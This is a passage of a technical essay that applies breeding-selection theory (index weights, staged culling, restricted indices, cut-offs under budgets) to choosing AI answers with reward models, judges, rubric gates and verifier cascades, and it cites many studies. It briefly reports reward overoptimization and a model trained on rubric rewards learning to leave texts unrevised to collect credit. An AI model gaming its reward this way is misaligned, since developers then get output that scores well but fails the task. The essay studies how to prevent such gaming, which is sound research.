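The index weights stay the same, but a score's correlation with quality does not. After the top fraction of a normal population is selected, the variance of the score falls by a proportion k = i(i − c), where i is the selection intensity and c the cut-off. The variance of target quality falls by kr². The accuracy of the same score among the survivors is then

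r × √[(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)].

For a score with an accuracy of 0.5, this gives:

| Fraction kept | Spread of the score among survivors | Spread of quality among survivors | Accuracy among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Even after very strict selection on one score, the survivors vary in quality nearly as much as the original candidates did. Their scores are now so close together that the score is a poor guide to quality. Selecting again on the same score therefore achieves little, but plenty of variation in quality remains for selection on a new score.

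The cut also lowers the apparent accuracy of a new judge. Suppose two judges each have an accuracy of 0.7 among all answers and make independent errors. After the first judge selects the top tenth, the second judge's accuracy among the survivors is 0.60. If the judges tend to make the same errors, so that their scores correlate at 0.8, the second judge's accuracy among the survivors is only 0.45. A developer who tests the second judge only on answers that passed the first cut may well conclude that it is bad.

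The lower figure is still relevant because it measures how well the second judge separates those particular survivors. But it doesn't measure how well the judge would do as the first stage, or after a different first stage. To measure that, the developer also needs expert marks for some of the rejected answers.

In 1975 the geneticist E. P. Cunningham used a general version of this adjustment to predict the gain from later stages. If the breeder has selected on an index W, the covariance between any two scores or qualities X and Y falls to

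cov(X, Y) − k × cov(X, W) × cov(Y, W) / var(W).

The breeder applies this to every entry in P and G, treats the survivors as a new normal population, calculates the gain from the next stage and adds it to the gain from the first. In the two-stage crop plan with five plots per survivor, this gives a total gain of 1.93, compared with 1.947 from the exact formula. The method is approximate because the survivors' scores no longer follow a normal curve. The errors are small if the indices at the two stages correlate at less than about 0.6, but grow quickly above that.

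Unfortunately, early selection is safest at these high correlations. Su and Dekkers (2019), in *Modeling Multi-Stage Selection*, note that breeders can select intensively at an early stage with little loss if the indices at different stages are highly correlated. If the correlation is low, an early cut may remove animals that would have been selected later. Su and Dekkers replaced the approximation in SelAction, a widely used program for predicting selection gains, with exact calculations for truncated normal distributions. They expect the problem to come up more often, since breeders can now first select young animals on DNA and collect other records only on the animals they keep.

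### Where to put the cut-offs

Cochran's formula gives the gain for any two cut-offs, and a breeder can try different pairs until the gain stops rising. With more stages, this trial and error quickly becomes impractical. *Optimum truncation points for independent culling level selection* (Ducrocq and Colleau, 1989) presents a method for finding the best cut-offs for up to six correlated scores or stages.

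Ducrocq and Colleau fix the total fraction to keep and look for the cut-offs that maximise the average quality of the selected candidates. At the best cut-offs, the candidates at the margin of each cut have the same average quality, counting only candidates that pass all the other cuts. If the marginal candidates at one cut were better than those at another, the breeder could raise the average quality of the selected group by loosening the first cut and tightening the second. Ducrocq and Colleau solve the equations by Newton's method, which improves an initial guess step by step. It usually took fewer than eight steps, but it needed a reasonable starting guess and can't guarantee the best solution overall.

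The best share of candidates to keep can vary quite a lot from stage to stage. In one example with four traits of nearly equal economic weight, where the breeder keeps 2.5% of the candidates overall, the successive stages keep 42%, 43%, 55% and 25% of those that reach them. In a dairy example with milk worth five times as much as body type, the best scheme doesn't select bulls on type at all.

The exact position of the cuts often matters less than these figures suggest. Ducrocq and Colleau found that yearly gain hardly changed over a wide range of values for some parameters. They still recommend calculating the optimum, so that breeders can see how much they give up by choosing a simpler or cheaper scheme near it.

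Costs can move the optimum much further. If every score were free and the second stage used the full index, it would be best to make no first cut. Xu and Muir, in *Selection index updating*, give an example with laying hens in which weighing a bird costs 17 cents, recording its eggs costs 179 and measuring how much it eats costs 250. Recording all three traits on every bird costs $4.46 per bird and gives a gain worth 30.97 cents. Without the feed measurement the gain is 30.92 cents, so that measurement accounts for more than half of the cost but adds only 0.05 cents of gain. If the breeder weighs every bird and records eggs only for the best 44.5% by weight, the cost falls from $1.96 to 96 cents, but the gain falls to 19.82 cents.

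Xu and Muir call this last scheme the most efficient because it produces the most gain for each cent spent. That is a questionable target for a breeder who sells stock, since each selected bird may have a very large number of descendants. They acknowledge that if a breed is multiplied many times before it reaches farmers, the best index is close to the one that ignores measurement costs. The crop trial avoids this problem because its goal is the largest gain within a fixed budget.

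Real breeding programmes involve more decisions than any of these formulas include. *Bridging tradition and innovation*, a review of computer simulation in plant breeding, notes that each of a programme's many steps can be done in several ways, and that the best combination depends on the crop and the costs. Breeders therefore often simulate whole programmes and compare the results.

### Decorrelated indices

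Before fast methods for multivariate normal calculations became available, breeders looked for a way to avoid these calculations, which are hard because the index at each stage correlates with the earlier ones. Xu and Muir proposed choosing the weights at each stage to maximize the new index's covariance with the target while keeping that index uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If the scores began as normal, a cut at one stage then leaves the next index normal, and the total gain is the sum of the gains from each stage.

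With two stages, the decorrelated index is the full index minus the first-stage index. In Xu and Muir's data on Rhode Island Red hens, the first stage uses only the age at which a hen lays her first egg. Age has a weight of −2.47 per day because hens that start laying early tend to be better. The full index adds laying rate, body weight and egg weight, and gives age a weight of −0.59. Subtracting the first-stage index changes the weight on age to +1.88, so after selecting hens that started laying early, the breeder favours those among them that started later.

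This happens because the decorrelated index measures only how far a hen has exceeded the prediction from the first stage. A hen that barely passed and then did slightly better than expected can outrank one that looked excellent at the first stage and then performed as predicted.

This method achieves 90% of the gain from recording everything on every hen when the breeder keeps 54% of the hens at the first stage and 20% overall. Xu and Muir suggest that the savings from culling 46% of the birds early may make up for the loss. But most of the loss comes from the decorrelation, since Cochran's formula gives 97% of the gain with the same first cut and the full index at the second stage. *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit* reports 97% to 98% of the single-stage gain for full two-stage indices in a real data set, whether the breeder kept 5% or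 30% of the candidates.

Börner and Reinsch tested decorrelated indices in their dairy programme and advise against using them. When they took the best schemes for full indices and recalculated them with decorrelated ones, the predicted yearly gain fell by up to 29%, and the gain from choosing the sires of bulls fell by up to 40%. But when each method used its own best scheme, the yearly gain with decorrelated indices was at most 5.5% lower than with full indices, and 2% lower on average.

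They lost so little partly because the search had shifted toward single-stage selection. A decorrelated index at the second stage has an accuracy of √(r₂² − r₁²), where r₁ is the accuracy of the first-stage index and r₂ that of the full second-stage index, so it becomes less accurate as the first stage improves. In one case the parents' records alone had an accuracy of 0.537. Adding the DNA test raised this to 0.754 with the full index, but the decorrelated index had an accuracy of only 0.530, slightly lower than before the test. Two-stage selection of cows' sires was best with full indices for 741 combinations of price and accuracy, but the search with decorrelated indices found a single stage best for 680 of them.

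## The case for minimum standards and worst-case scores

The arguments for a combined index and for staged selection both assume that the selector wants the highest average quality. Finney conceded that culling might suit a breeder who also needs to keep certain failures rare, but did not compare it with the index for that case. The corresponding view in AI is that some failures, such as dangerous medical advice, should disqualify an answer, however good the rest of it is.

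Suppose a developer scores medical answers from 0 to 10 for thoroughness and for safety, and considers anything below 5 on safety dangerous. With equal weights, an answer with 10 for thoroughness and 3 for safety beats one with 6 for each. Doubling the weight on safety reverses this, but an answer with 10 and 4 still beats one with 7 and 5. If the scores are whole numbers, safety needs more than ten times the weight of thoroughness to ensure that no dangerous answer beats a safe one. Thoroughness then matters only when safety scores are equal, so a useless answer with 9 for safety beats a thorough one with 8. Rejecting every answer that scores below 5 for safety avoids both problems, because the weights then only have to rank the safe answers.

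Answers that are good in one respect and unacceptable in another are fairly common. In *ShellBench* (2026), AI agents made 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion.

### A different target or a different aim

One reason not to add the scores is that merit itself may not be a sum, as with code that may not run, but ranking on expected merit already deals with that. A separate reason is that the selector may want to limit how often failures occur instead of putting a value on them, as Finney's breeder does.

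Cochran's argument can be extended to this second aim. For each answer, let h be its expected thoroughness given all its scores, and f the probability that it is dangerous. The best rule ranks answers on

**h − κf**,

with κ just large enough to bring the share of dangerous answers down to the limit. Any other rule that selects the same number of answers has an average h − κf that is no higher. If it also selects no more dangerous answers, its average h can't be higher either.

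Even here, the best rule ranks candidates on a single number. If the safety score is accurate, f drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the limit, and the rule works much like a cut-off. If the score is noisy, f falls gradually, and the rule will sometimes accept a slightly riskier answer because that answer is much more thorough. A developer who wants to limit the risk of every single answer should instead reject answers whose f is too high and rank the rest on h. This is a true minimum standard, but it applies to a probability based on all the scores.

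### Holding one trait constant

Breeders can also protect a trait with the restricted index, which Kempthorne and Nordskog introduced in 1959. It gives the largest gain in merit that is possible without changing the average of a chosen trait. Under selection, that average changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with the index, b′c, where c lists the trait's covariances with the scores. The breeder therefore needs weights that make b′c zero, and the equation for the weights becomes

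**Pb = Ga − μc**,

where μ is whatever number achieves this. Smith's equation would have the same right-hand side if the protected trait were worth μ less per unit. A restricted index is therefore an ordinary index with a different price for one trait, which the breeder chooses to get the desired result.

Endelman (2023), in *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials*, compared the two kinds of index on data from 943 potato clones. Potatoes for chips should yield well and fry to a light colour, but high-yielding clones tend to mature late. At a selection intensity of 1, an index with equal weights on yield and colour would improve yield by 0.53 genetic standard deviations and colour by 0.52, but delay maturity by 0.47. The restricted index keeps average maturity constant by putting a negative weight on lateness. Colour would still improve by 0.51, but yield by only 0.30,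 so the total gain in the two traits would be 23% lower.

The merit lost by holding one trait constant depends heavily on how the traits correlate. In *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, with two equally valuable traits, the ordinary index gained 13.5% more merit than the restricted one when the genetic correlation was −0.5, and 112.2% more when it was +0.5. When the correlation is positive, selecting on the first trait would also improve the second, and the restriction prevents that. Endelman's method can also handle a one-sided limit, such as "no later than now", which allows the improvement.

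A restricted index keeps a trait's average from changing, but individual candidates can still have unacceptable values. If the index and maturity are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are also independent, so if a tenth of the clones mature too late, about a tenth of the selected clones will too. A developer could use such an index to stop best-of-n from making answers longer on average, but it would not keep dangerous answers away from users.

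A cut-off does not necessarily protect the average. *Optimum breeding strategies* also has a wheat example in which high-yielding lines tend to have less protein. With selection on DNA followed by field trials, average protein fell by 0.03 percentage points a year under culling. The restricted index kept protein constant and still raised yield 8% faster than culling did. The comparison is a little unfair to culling, because the cut-offs were set to maximise total merit and protein had a low price. A breeder who wanted to protect protein would have set a stricter cut-off for it.

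### Pessimistic scores in AI

When several reward models score the same quality, a developer can guard against overrated answers in two ways:

- worst case: R = min(R₁, …, R_k)
- uncertainty penalty: R = mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ × variance(R₁, …, R_k)

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared both with the plain mean. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges and chose the better answer in each pair. To imitate human disagreement, the researchers flipped 25% of its choices in one version of the data. They trained five small reward models on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers.

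At the largest n, the ensembles' picks had gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean data, and up to about 75% higher with noisy data. With noisy data, the plain mean eventually overoptimized, meaning that its picks' gold scores fell as n grew. The minimum and the penalty did not overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

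The experiment also suggests how the penalty helps. During reinforcement learning with noisy data, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean score, but only about 20% with the penalty. Training on the mean had apparently moved the language model towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. Using the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, but it does not protect against errors that all the models share.

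Coste and colleagues' result shows that the mean of several scores can be a poor estimate of expected quality when one of those scores is sometimes far too high. It does not show that the average gold score is the wrong aim, because they used that average to measure their results.

When the errors are purely random, ranking answers by their lowest score makes selection worse than ranking them by their mean score. Suppose five reward models have independent normal errors with the same variance as quality. Every answer's lowest score then falls below its quality by the same amount on average, which doesn't affect the ranking, but the lowest score is noisier than the mean.

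| Score used for ranking | Error variance | Accuracy | Approximate gain from the best of 16, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Mean of five | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.56 |
| Minimum of five | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.47 |

Here the minimum of five models is about as accurate as the mean of two. The uncertainty penalty reduces accuracy less, and Coste and colleagues found that it worked well over a wide range of λ. They acknowledge that the minimum can be too conservative. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still favours the minimum, partly because it is simpler. It puts several small output layers on one shared model so that the ensemble needs fewer computing resources.

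Adding more models to a worst-case ensemble does not always help. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts and train one language model on each. They then favour answers whose lowest probability across the models is high. In their analysis, the best number of models is the smallest that guarantees pessimism.

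*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalises uncertainty using only one reward model. A second network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward. Yu, Wu and Block trained the second network on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested the method on answers from Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512 answers.

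| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, selecting by the reward alone reached 79.3% when there were fewer answers to choose from, so a developer who had tuned the number of answers well would have gained much less from the penalty. On the other two tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. An index with well-estimated weights would have given the reward little or no weight there. The results therefore show mainly that typicality was a good score and the reward was a bad one, which is weak support for worst-case selection. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer that lacked the required final line from 1st to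 996th out of 1,000.

### Gates before ranking

Rubrics bring back the original problem of separate qualities, because under a weighted sum like the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, many minor points can make up for a serious omission. Several later methods use a gate, which withholds some or all of the reward unless the answer meets certain conditions:

- *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and by 0 otherwise.
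- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) pays R = goal + g(goal) × (other rewards), where g is near zero for wrong answers. For a search agent, g is F × sigmoid(F), where F is the answer's F1 score, a measure of its overlap with the correct answer. This is a soft gate: it pays 73% of the other rewards for a perfect answer and 31% for one with an F of 0.5.

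*FACES* (2026) compares four ways of combining rewards for emotional support conversations. A linear sum placed 11 replies with a critical failure in the top quarter, while the other three rules, including a multiplicative gate, placed none there.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the most informative experiment on gates. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions, using different ways of combining the same criteria. They measured how much of the rubric the model's answers covered and whether the answers met physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

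| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
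| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum did badly because it added a fixed amount to the reward for each criterion met, however easy that criterion was. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. If criteria are grouped and a group counts only when all its criteria are met, meeting an easy one adds nothing unless the answer also meets the hard ones.

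But partial credit and a single overall mark, which is itself a combined score, both worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups. The results are good evidence against rewarding each criterion separately, but only weak evidence that hard minimums are necessary. Every trained version scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. When all the criteria were in a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers had the same reward for every answer, which left the model nothing to learn from in those sets.

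*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) offers better support for hard gates. It uses rubrics only to accept or reject groups of sampled answers, and trains on the accepted groups with a separate reward. Merging the rubric score into the reward gave worse results on a text-revision task and a medical task. On the revision task, the model learned to leave texts unrevised, because partial rubric scores still rewarded confident answers with no content. The gates had little effect on a third task, contract analysis, where the answers' fixed format made it hard to write useful criteria.

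These are all training methods, whereas *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tests a gate for choosing from a fixed pool of answers. On questions about retrieved documents, the rule returns the most common answer by default. The AI judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the common answer does not. If neither appears, the rule accepts a newly derived answer that does. On 300 questions, the rule got 17.3% right, compared with 15.7% for the judge alone and 15.3% for majority vote.

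On another 30 questions, the scores were 26.7%, 10% and 20%, or only eight, three and six correct answers. The rule changed the majority answer eight times on these questions, and four of those changes introduced newly derived answers, so not all of the gain came from restraining the judge. A related gate made no measurable difference when used as a training reward.

### What a cut-off guarantees

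A cut-off applies to an imperfect score, so some bad candidates pass. Suppose the safety of answers follows a normal distribution, answers more than one standard deviation below the mean are dangerous, and the safety score has an accuracy of 0.7. Before selection, 15.9% of answers are dangerous. If the developer rejects every answer whose safety score is more than one standard deviation below the mean, 8.9% of the remaining answers are still dangerous, and 47% of the rejected answers were acceptable.

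To reduce the share of dangerous answers among those that pass to 1%, the developer must set the cut-off about half a standard deviation above the mean. That cut-off rejects 70% of all answers and 64% of the acceptable ones. If the developer then ranks the remaining answers on a score that tends to be higher for dangerous answers, more than 1% of the chosen answers will be dangerous.

Poorly chosen criteria cause similar losses. The gate that Zhang and colleagues used rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents. For one set of tasks in *ShellBench*, a criterion required the plan to account for a school pickup, and an answer could fail by not mentioning it. Of 846 attempts at those tasks, 646 failed this criterion, so a gate on it would have rejected 76% of them.

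False rejections accumulate as the developer adds gates. If each gate wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and the errors are independent, five gates reject 23% of good answers and 20 gates reject 64%. This loss may be acceptable if each gate checks for a different serious failure.

If several judges check for the same failure, it is usually better to average their scores and apply one cut-off to the average. Suppose five judges make independent errors, and an answer's true safety is above the cut-off by one standard deviation of a judge's error. The answer has a 42% chance of passing all five judges separately, but a 99% chance of passing on their average. An answer equally far below the cut-off has a 0.01% chance of passing all five and a 1.3% chance of passing on the average. If 1.3% is too high, the developer can raise the cut-off on the average.

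## Does the cost of scoring decide the matter?

Averaging five judges takes about five times as much work as running one, and this extra work is not included in Cochran's proof. With equal budgets, staged selection usually gains more than scoring every candidate with every judge. Its advantage can be very large when candidates take little work to produce, but it can disappear when they take more.

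### A worked example

Suppose a cheap judge has an accuracy of 0.5 and costs 1 per answer, and an expensive judge has an accuracy of 0.8 and costs 50. Their errors are independent, the answers themselves cost nothing, and the developer has 400 to spend on choosing one answer. The figures below are approximations that treat quality and scores as normally distributed, even among the answers that pass a first cut.

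Scoring an answer with both judges uses 51 units of the budget, so the budget covers seven answers. With the best weights, the combined score has an accuracy of 0.82. The best of seven normal draws lies 1.35 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the average gain is 1.35 × 0.82 = 1.11 standard deviations of quality.

Used alone, the cheap judge can score 400 answers. The best of 400 draws lies, on average, 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 2.97 × 0.5 = 1.48. The cheap judge is much less accurate, but it lets the developer choose from 57 times as many answers.

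For staged selection, the developer could run the cheap judge on 100 answers and spend the other 300 on the expensive judge for the best six:

1. The best six of 100 have cheap scores 1.95 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying by the accuracy of 0.5 gives an average quality 0.974 above that of a random answer.
2. The six still differ a lot in quality. The expensive score accounts for 0.429 of the variance in quality, beyond what the cheap score explains, and the remaining differences in cheap score add about 0.037. The expected quality of the six, given both scores, therefore has a standard deviation of √0.466 = 0.68.
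3. The best of six draws lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of the six adds 0.864.

The total is about 1.84, which is 65% more than scoring seven answers with both judges gives. Sending the best four of 200 or the best five of 150 to the expensive judge raises it to 1.88.

Scoring seven answers with both judges leaves enough of the budget to run the cheap judge on another 43. If the developer instead scores all 50 with the cheap judge first, and gives only the best seven to the expensive judge, the gain rises from 1.11 to 1.71.

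### Where the order changes

The next table varies the price of the expensive judge and the accuracy of the cheap one. The budget is still 400, and the last column uses the best split found.

| Cheap judge's accuracy | Expensive judge's price | Both on every answer | Expensive alone | Cheap alone | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 1.88 |
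| 0.5 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.48 | not affordable |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.24 |

With a cheap judge of accuracy 0.5, using both judges on every answer beats using the cheap judge alone only if the expensive judge costs less than about 21. Staged selection leads in every row where the developer's budget allows it. The best staged plan can't do worse than two of its three rivals, because both are special cases of staged selection. Using both judges on every answer is a staged plan with no first cut, and using the cheap judge alone is a staged plan whose first cut leaves one answer.

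Staged selection can do worse than the expensive judge alone, because it spends part of the budget on the cheap judge. But when one expensive score costs as much as 50 cheap ones, this happens only if the cheap judge's accuracy is below about 0.04, so even a very weak first judge is worth running.

Staged selection can also lose its advantage if the budget is split poorly between the two judges. With a cheap judge of accuracy 0.7, sending the best six of 100 answers to the expensive judge gains about 2.07, no more than using the cheap judge alone on 400 answers. The best split sends only three of 250. The gains from staged selection would all be lower if the two judges tended to make the same errors.

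### Breeding under a fixed budget

Breeders have compared whole programmes at equal cost, by calculation rather than by running them. Börner and Reinsch searched for the best dairy scheme within a budget of €719,050 a year, the cost of testing 50 young bulls through their daughters.

Even when DNA tests cost €20 each, the best scheme never tested all 500 bull calves. One reason is that once a good share of them were tested, testing more added very little, while the same money could pay for tests on the far more numerous heifers. In 802 of the 975 combinations of price and accuracy, more than half of the spending went on testing females.

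The price of the DNA test had almost no effect on yearly gain, because the search reallocated the budget as the price changed. Accuracy mattered much more. Yearly gain ranged from 113 kg of milk, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a price near €400, to 237 kg, with an accuracy of 0.9 and a price of €20. None of the best schemes relied on parents' and daughters' records without a DNA test in between.

These results reflect time as well as money, because the search compared schemes on their gain per year. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* compares two ways of spending a crop-breeding budget worth 10,000 field plots: DNA predictions followed by one field trial, or two field trials. With two negatively correlated traits and a prediction accuracy of only 0.3, the scheme with DNA predictions gained 44.9% more per year. Extending the trend to an accuracy of zero, where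 the predictions are useless, still leaves that scheme ahead, so much of its lead must come from its shorter cycle. The budget leaves out the cost of building the prediction model, which could be substantial for a breeder starting from nothing.

In Xu and Muir's example, recording eggs only for the heavier hens halved the cost per bird but reduced the gain by 36%. The savings would let the breeder test twice as many birds and keep half as large a fraction of them. To make up the lost gain, selection intensity would have to rise by about 56%. Going from the top half to the top quarter raises it by 59%, but going from the top fifth to the top tenth raises it by only 25%. So at equal cost, this staged scheme would be worthwhile only for a breeder who had been keeping about half the birds. This rough estimate ignores the cost of hatching and feeding the extra birds.

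### When answers cost more than cheap scores

An AI developer also has to pay to generate extra candidates. If each answer in the first example costs 50 to generate, the developer can afford to generate five answers, run the cheap judge on all of them and the expensive judge on the best two, for a gain of about 0.82. Generating four answers and using only the expensive judge also gains about 0.82. The staged plan loses its advantage because the developer can no longer afford the large first pool that produced it.

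Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the computation needed to generate and score solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Generating 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them all took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations with a small verifier that outputs only a number, and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ with Heimdall, a large verifier that writes out its reasoning. Generating a solution therefore took about 49 times as much computation as scoring it with the small verifier, and checking it with Heimdall took about 76 times as much.

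The next table uses these prices with a budget of 4,000. It keeps the example's accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8, which were not measured on the two verifiers.

| Plan | Gain if solutions are free | Gain if each solution costs 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| Expensive judge alone | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Both judges on every solution | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| Staged, best split | 2.62 | 1.83 |

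Including the cost of generating solutions reduces staged selection's lead over full scoring from 41% to 8%. If solutions are free to generate, the developer should score about 2,000 and send the best 26 to the expensive judge. If each solution costs 49 to generate, the developer should generate only about 60 and send the best 13.

Montgomery and colleagues compared the low-compute verifier with Heimdall at equal total compute, running each on every solution. Choosing from 32 solutions, the low-compute verifier alone got 60.8% of the AIME 2025 problems right, while taking the most common answer got 66.6%. Combining the verifier's scores with this vote raised the result to 69.1%. That combination beat Heimdall, which also took the vote into account, at every compute budget up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about enough to generate 35 solutions. With larger budgets, extra solutions helped less and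 Heimdall did better.

This is a good test at equal compute, but it supports combining low-compute scores rather than staging. It also shows that a pipeline can get such a score by counting how many answers agree, which takes almost no compute and doesn't require a trained judge.

### Stopping weak answers early

Rejecting weak answers before they are finished saves computation on generation as well as scoring. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores partial answers with a reward model and drops the lowest. In one illustration, the ideal cut-off would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the best answer, although nobody could have known that cut-off in advance. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that the scores of partial answers fluctuate because developers usually train reward models on complete answers. An answer with a low early score may still finish with a very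 high one.

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, tried to avoid this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Their method works on several partial solutions, called beams, at once. The model writes the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the next step for each beam, and the reward model scores these fragments. The method then drops three-quarters of the beams, completes the step for the rest, and starts four new continuations from each.

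The researchers use a simple model to predict how closely an early score matches the final one. If a step's score were a sum of independent contributions from its L tokens, the score after τ tokens would correlate with the final score at √(τ/L). A correlation of 0.8 would then require 64% of the tokens. In their measurements, the correlation was already 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But these are correlations with the reward model's own final score, so if that score is a poor guide to whether the solution is right, the early score may be just as poor.

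Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection reduced compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without making results worse, but their detailed results are less uniform. On SAT-MATH, a set of school mathematics questions, Llama 3.2 3B with four beams and the MathShepherd reward model answered 37.1% of questions correctly without early rejection and 32.6% with rejection after 64 tokens.

The results also allow something close to an equal-cost comparison, because eight beams with early rejection used less compute than four without it:

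| Generating model and reward model | Compute, four beams without early rejection | Accuracy | Compute, eight beams with early rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MathShepherd | 1.32 | 37.1% | 1.08 | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 1.25 | 40.4% | 0.83 | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MathShepherd | 2.42 | 37.9% | 1.37 | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Skywork | 1.37 | 31.6% | 1.28 | 43.3% |

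Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and early rejection happens after 64 tokens. It helped Qwen a lot and slightly hurt Llama. But Llama with 32 beams and early rejection beat Llama with 16 beams and no early rejection by 1.2 points with MathShepherd and 0.4 with Skywork, again using less compute.

Qwen often did better with early rejection even when the number of beams was the same. The theory of staged selection doesn't predict that, because a complete step should give at least as much information as a fragment. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that dropping weak beams early lets the search explore other solutions. It's also possible that the reward models scored Qwen's long, exploratory steps less accurately once they were complete.

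### Cheap judges before expensive ones

The case for a first cut is strongest when the final check takes a great deal of compute. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve their scores. They say it is feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program. Users can set up an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly hard tests in which a program advances only if it did well on all the earlier ones. If a one-hour test passed a tenth of the programs on to a 100-hour evaluation, the average would fall from 100 compute-hours per program to 11, and the same amount of compute would cover about nine times as many programs.

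Novikov and colleagues used the cascade in their search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Their system found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of that kind, which was 56 years old. But they didn't compare the cascade with full evaluation using the same amount of compute, so it is unclear how much the cascade contributed.

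*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests this much more directly. Its system generates a few solutions to a reasoning problem, scores them all with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and sends the top few to a 14-billion-parameter judge. It then ranks the solutions by a weighted sum of both scores and the frequency of each answer. If the first solutions agree and score well, it generates no more. Cost here means the number of tokens each model processes multiplied by its size in billions of parameters, and it includes generation as well as scoring.

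| Method | Accuracy | Cost per problem, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of 4 answers | 80.63% | 383 |
| CoBa, up to 4 solutions, 2 to the larger judge | 82.92% | 392 |
| Early-stopping rule | 83.50% | 333 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 84.53% | 768 |
| CoBa, up to 8 solutions, 4 to the larger judge | 85.13% | 630 |
| Model's own evaluation of nearly every solution | 85.20% | 1,237 |

CoBa beat a vote over four answers by 2.3 points with almost the same compute, and matched the accuracy of broad evaluation with about half the compute. The second comparison holds accuracy equal instead of compute, but it supports staging just as well. However, a rule that only decided when to stop generating solutions beat the smaller version of CoBa with less compute, so some of CoBa's savings probably come from generating fewer solutions and not from using the larger judge selectively. CoBa's two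 judges are also close in size, so the ratio of their compute is far below the 50 in the worked example.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compares staged and full checking of partial solutions, using verifier calls as the main measure of compute. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, checking everything took 64 calls per problem and got 45.0% right. Using gates to skip some checks took 58 calls and got 47.6%. The full method, which adds learned rules for deciding what to check, took 44.8 calls and got 55.2%, so most of the improvement came from the learned rules. Extra checks shouldn't lower accuracy if the scores are weighted correctly, so the lower accuracy of full checking suggests that the verifier gave high scores to some bad partial solutions.

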